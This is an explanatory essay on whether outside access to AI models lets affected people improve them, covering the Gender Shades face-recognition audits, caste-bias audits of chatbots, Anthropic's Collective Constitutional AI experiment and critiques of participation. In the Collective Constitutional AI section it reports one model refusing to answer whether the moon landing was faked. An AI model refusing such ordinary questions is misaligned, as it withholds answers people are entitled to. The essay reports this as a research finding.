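Te Hiku Media could refuse to release a speech recogniser that misspelt words spoken in the local accent, because it had built the recogniser itself. Most people have no such say, because another company built the models that they, their employer or their clinic use. Supporters of wider access argue that it would give these people some influence over that company. On their account, people with access find out how a model affects them and turn their findings into published evidence, test questions or training data; developers or regulators respond, and later models work better for them.

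Access directly helps with only the first two steps. The other two depend on whether the company, or somebody with authority over it, decides to act. If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, one attempt in 16 would lead to a better model. Perfect access would make the first step certain, but that would raise the rate to only one in eight.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-documented success came before chatbots. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. In their set of photographs, 45 per cent of the faces were women's and 46 per cent had darker skin. In some widely used sets only about 5 per cent of faces had darker skin, so a program could score well on them and still fail badly on dark-skinned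 people. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) reports that Face++ got the gender wrong for 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and the other two took about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each program served worst and best.

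| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7% |

Naming the companies seems to have worked, although the comparison can't show whether Amazon and Kairos had improved more slowly, because nobody had tested them in 2017. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Amazon also released a new version after a public audit named it, and found notably larger disparities at Clarifai, which no public audit had tested on this task. This evidence covers only a handful of companies, but taken together it is fairly persuasive.

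The auditors needed only the access that any paying customer had. The case therefore supports letting outsiders test products freely, but it provides little evidence about whether they need to see a model's internals.

The improvements were also narrow. In 2019 a US government agency tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. The rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. To get more varied photographs, IBM took them from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Some of the people an audit is meant to help may have preferred not to be recognised by these programs at all.

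### Caste bias in language models

Researchers still run audits of this kind. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tests two image generators from Google and OpenAI for gender and skin-tone bias. For language models, the closest parallel to *Gender Shades* is probably the work on caste. Caste is a hereditary hierarchy with roots in South Asia, in which Dalits, the group at the bottom, have long faced discrimination and violence.

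Singha, a Dalit user, encountered caste bias when he used ChatGPT for an academic cover letter. He told his story to MIT Technology Review, which reported in October 2025 that such bias was rampant in OpenAI's products, including GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Academics had also been measuring it. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues audited GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* For *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) ran five studies covering a comprehensive set of Indian occupations and every district in the country.

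*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, July 2026) compared responses to the same prompts from Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames associated with dominant castes. For a person doing manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok suggested "Ramesh Valmiki", a surname tied to communities that have been forced into this work. When polishing an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit". Claude kept the word for one person and deleted it for another, while Grok usually kept it.

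So people with ordinary accounts managed the first two steps of the argument, but their evidence has gaps. The July audit omits model versions and the number of times each prompt was run, so another group would struggle to check whether a later Gemini does better. It also covered different companies from the 2025 investigation, so comparing the two can't show whether OpenAI's models improved. To measure improvement, somebody would need to send identical prompts to successive models, as Raji and Buolamwini did with photographs.

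Work on caste bias has stalled at the third step. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, no binding rule in India requires developers to test for caste bias or publish the results. In the United States, by contrast, an executive order in July 2025 sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, and by October OpenAI had a test of political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, described in its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the company found 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models.

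The timing doesn't prove that the order caused the work, because politicians in both parties had already been complaining and OpenAI may have started before the order. OpenAI also wrote the test and graded its own models' answers. Still, a government that buys AI had threatened to reject biased products, and no comparably powerful customer had made that threat over caste bias.

OpenAI uses some local knowledge from India, which its chief executive has called its second-largest market. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes how Indian experts in ten fields wrote difficult questions about their own regions and criteria for grading the answers. OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models failed. These experts influence what the company measures, which few outside auditors do. But OpenAI set the method and decides how to respond to low scores.

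Some outsiders get results much faster than others. Anthropic ended the secrecy around Fable 5's limits on AI research a day after the model's release, when well-known AI researchers complained. They had learned of the limits from Anthropic's system card, not from testing the model. A Dalit job applicant can use the same model, but her complaint is unlikely to reach the news as quickly.

### Collective Constitutional AI

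A developer can also ask for the public's views before training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI system judges which answer fits a principle better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

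The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race, because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. On Polis, an online platform for public consultation, participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't satisfy, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

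Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B support a statement. Because group A was nearly twice as large, more than four-fifths of all participants would agree, but the score would be only 0.57. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, for example changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

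*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because the larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one. But it protects only groups big enough to be visible in the voting patterns. A community that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about ten people in the sample, too few to form its own group.

The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds, so differences between the models should come from the constitutions.

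| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. A gap of 22 Elo points means that the model with Anthropic's constitution would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. Bias about disability fell by a comparatively large amount, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The model with the public's constitution also answered some questions that the other model avoided. For example, it explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

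The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, and impartiality makes its answers less like their own.

This experiment shows that public input can change a model in measurable ways. Huang and colleagues didn't directly test how faithfully the model follows each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) still described this as an open question. The participants also had no power over Anthropic's products, but the company said in March 2024 that it had added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. To contribute that idea, participants needed an invitation but no special access to a model.

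### Changing a copy of the model

A community can fine-tune an open-weight model without waiting for an invitation from the developer. A Dalit organisation, for example, could train one to keep the word "Dalit" when editing a biography. The organisation wouldn't need the developer's permission, and the developer couldn't undo the change.

But the organisation would have changed only its own copy. If a recruiter uses the original model to shorten applicants' biographies, the model will still drop the word. Fine-tuning gives control to people who choose which model they use, but it does little for people who are assessed with a model someone else chose, and many complaints about bias come from them.

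A community organisation could publish its training examples for developers to use, but a developer could ignore them, or build them into a product and sell it back to the community. Some Māori organisations keep their recordings private partly because of the second risk.

Chan and colleagues suggest that civil society groups could fine-tune models to check facts in the media, and that broad access to fine-tuning could stop large companies and governments from being the only ones able to adapt powerful models. They also warn that the same techniques could help small groups prepare attacks, and that it may be impossible to test all the modified models for danger. When people can use a model without the developer's consent, the developer's judgement doesn't limit what they do with it, which matters more as open-weight models become more capable.

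Regional models might put some indirect pressure on developers. RUSI lists several, including Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. A company that loses customers to such models has a reason to improve its own. RUSI acknowledges that US companies may not care much about customers in poorer countries, but thinks the popularity of Chinese open-weight models should worry them.

### Access without power

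Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that inviting people to take part can disguise their lack of power. They cite the British Empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make its own rule look legitimate. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Most of the paper's authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism comes at least partly from inside the industry.

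IBM changed its product after *Gender Shades*, although the researchers had no power to compel it. But the companies had their own reason to act, because reducing errors on darker-skinned women gave them a more accurate product to sell. Campaigners who wanted the companies to stop selling face recognition to the police had a harder time. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused those sales only in June 2020, after mass protests over racial equality. Companies seem more willing to respond to an audit by improving a product than by giving up a market.

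General-purpose models present a further difficulty, a limit on participation that Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call the "participatory ceiling". They rate most efforts to involve the public in these models near the bottom of a four-level scale, which runs from consultation, where a developer asks people what they prefer, through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, where people shape the entire design. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants could vote on principles but not on whether to build the model, what data to train it on or how to use it. The developers also dropped statements that divided people, such as those on whether an AI should put individual or collective good first, although public decisions matter most when people disagree.

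Their explanation is partly commercial, since companies answer to shareholders and have little reason to share control. But they expect the difficulty to remain even if a university or government ran the model, because people know most about their own circumstances and have to argue about abstractions when a model is meant for everyone. A schoolteacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for all users.

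Suresh and colleagues therefore propose that communities focus on a layer between the general model and the finished product. In healthcare, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects and use them to fine-tune a shared transcription model. They could also list the errors that auditors should look for, such as known biases in how doctors assess pain. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use the model. These examples are hypothetical but based on discussions with experts. This approach needs more access than an audit, because the groups must fine-tune the model and keep using the same version. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning makes its models poorly suited to this work, so most such projects would have to start from open-weight models.

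Open weights don't remove the dependence on large companies either. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that companies use the word "open" for very different things, often as marketing. The later journal version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that talk of openness can distract from how concentrated the industry is. The patient groups in the example would still rely on somebody else's base model and chips. If their version worked well, the base model's developer could learn from it for free. These limits are a good reason not to treat open weights as a cure for concentrated power, but a weaker reason to avoid them, because the groups would have even less control over a closed model.

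### Which kind of democratisation does access deliver?

AI companies often say they are democratising AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four things the companies might mean, and access contributes much more to some of these than to others.

| What becomes more democratic | What it means | What access contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A lot, where people can afford it and it works in their language |
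| Development | More people help to design or adapt models | Fine-tuning and open weights make it possible, while a chat account adds little |
| Profits | More people share in the money that AI companies earn | Very little, since using a model gives nobody a share of that money |
| Governance | Affected people help decide how AI is built, used and shared | Evidence for their arguments, but no vote |

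The four can conflict. Suppose a citizens' assembly heard from virologists and security experts and decided that only licensed laboratories should use a model's virology skills. Fewer people would have access, but the decision would be more democratic than one Anthropic made alone. Seger and colleagues suggest the term "broad accessibility" for simply making AI available to everyone.

The paper also describes how to give the public a real say. It favours assemblies chosen by lot to represent the population, with access to experts, because volunteers tend to be people with time and strong views. Meta has already run such a process on a nearly global scale. A company can still ignore the result, which is why Birhane and colleagues insist that consultations by private companies can't replace democratic politics.

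### When have outside findings changed anything?

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It compares 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. Only some of the audits led to the changes the auditors wanted. Academic researchers usually measured a problem without demanding anything specific, and only 14 per cent of the abstracts on particular products, models or algorithms contained the word "accountability".

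Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations helped end the use of a US algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients, and helped bring about a legal settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts. Campaigners also succeeded, often in court. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order against algorithm-based cuts in support for people with developmental disabilities.

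The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics because it sets hundreds of ordinary papers against a few of the best-known newsrooms and campaign groups, whose failures get less attention. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and *Gender Shades* was itself an academic study. But the successful cases share features that are hard to explain by selection alone. The auditors named a company or agency and said what it should change. Somebody else, such as a court, a regulator or a competitor, then gave that company or agency a strong reason to act.

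Auditors whom a company hires can test a product before release, but this early or privileged access has mattered less than one might expect. They may struggle to persuade managers to act and may not be free to publish. HireVue, which sells recruitment software, paid a consultancy to audit its tools, but it did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. An audit can make things worse if a company uses it to look responsible without changing anything, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls "audit-washing".

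Developers could make the later steps more likely without giving up control of their models. *Gender Shades* gave companies about two months to respond before it named them, and the second round of tests showed which had improved. An access programme could similarly set a deadline for the developer to answer each finding and have it promise to rerun the researcher's test on its next model. Rerunning a few thousand prompts would cost OpenAI or Anthropic almost nothing, and communities would have a public record of which complaints had led to a change.
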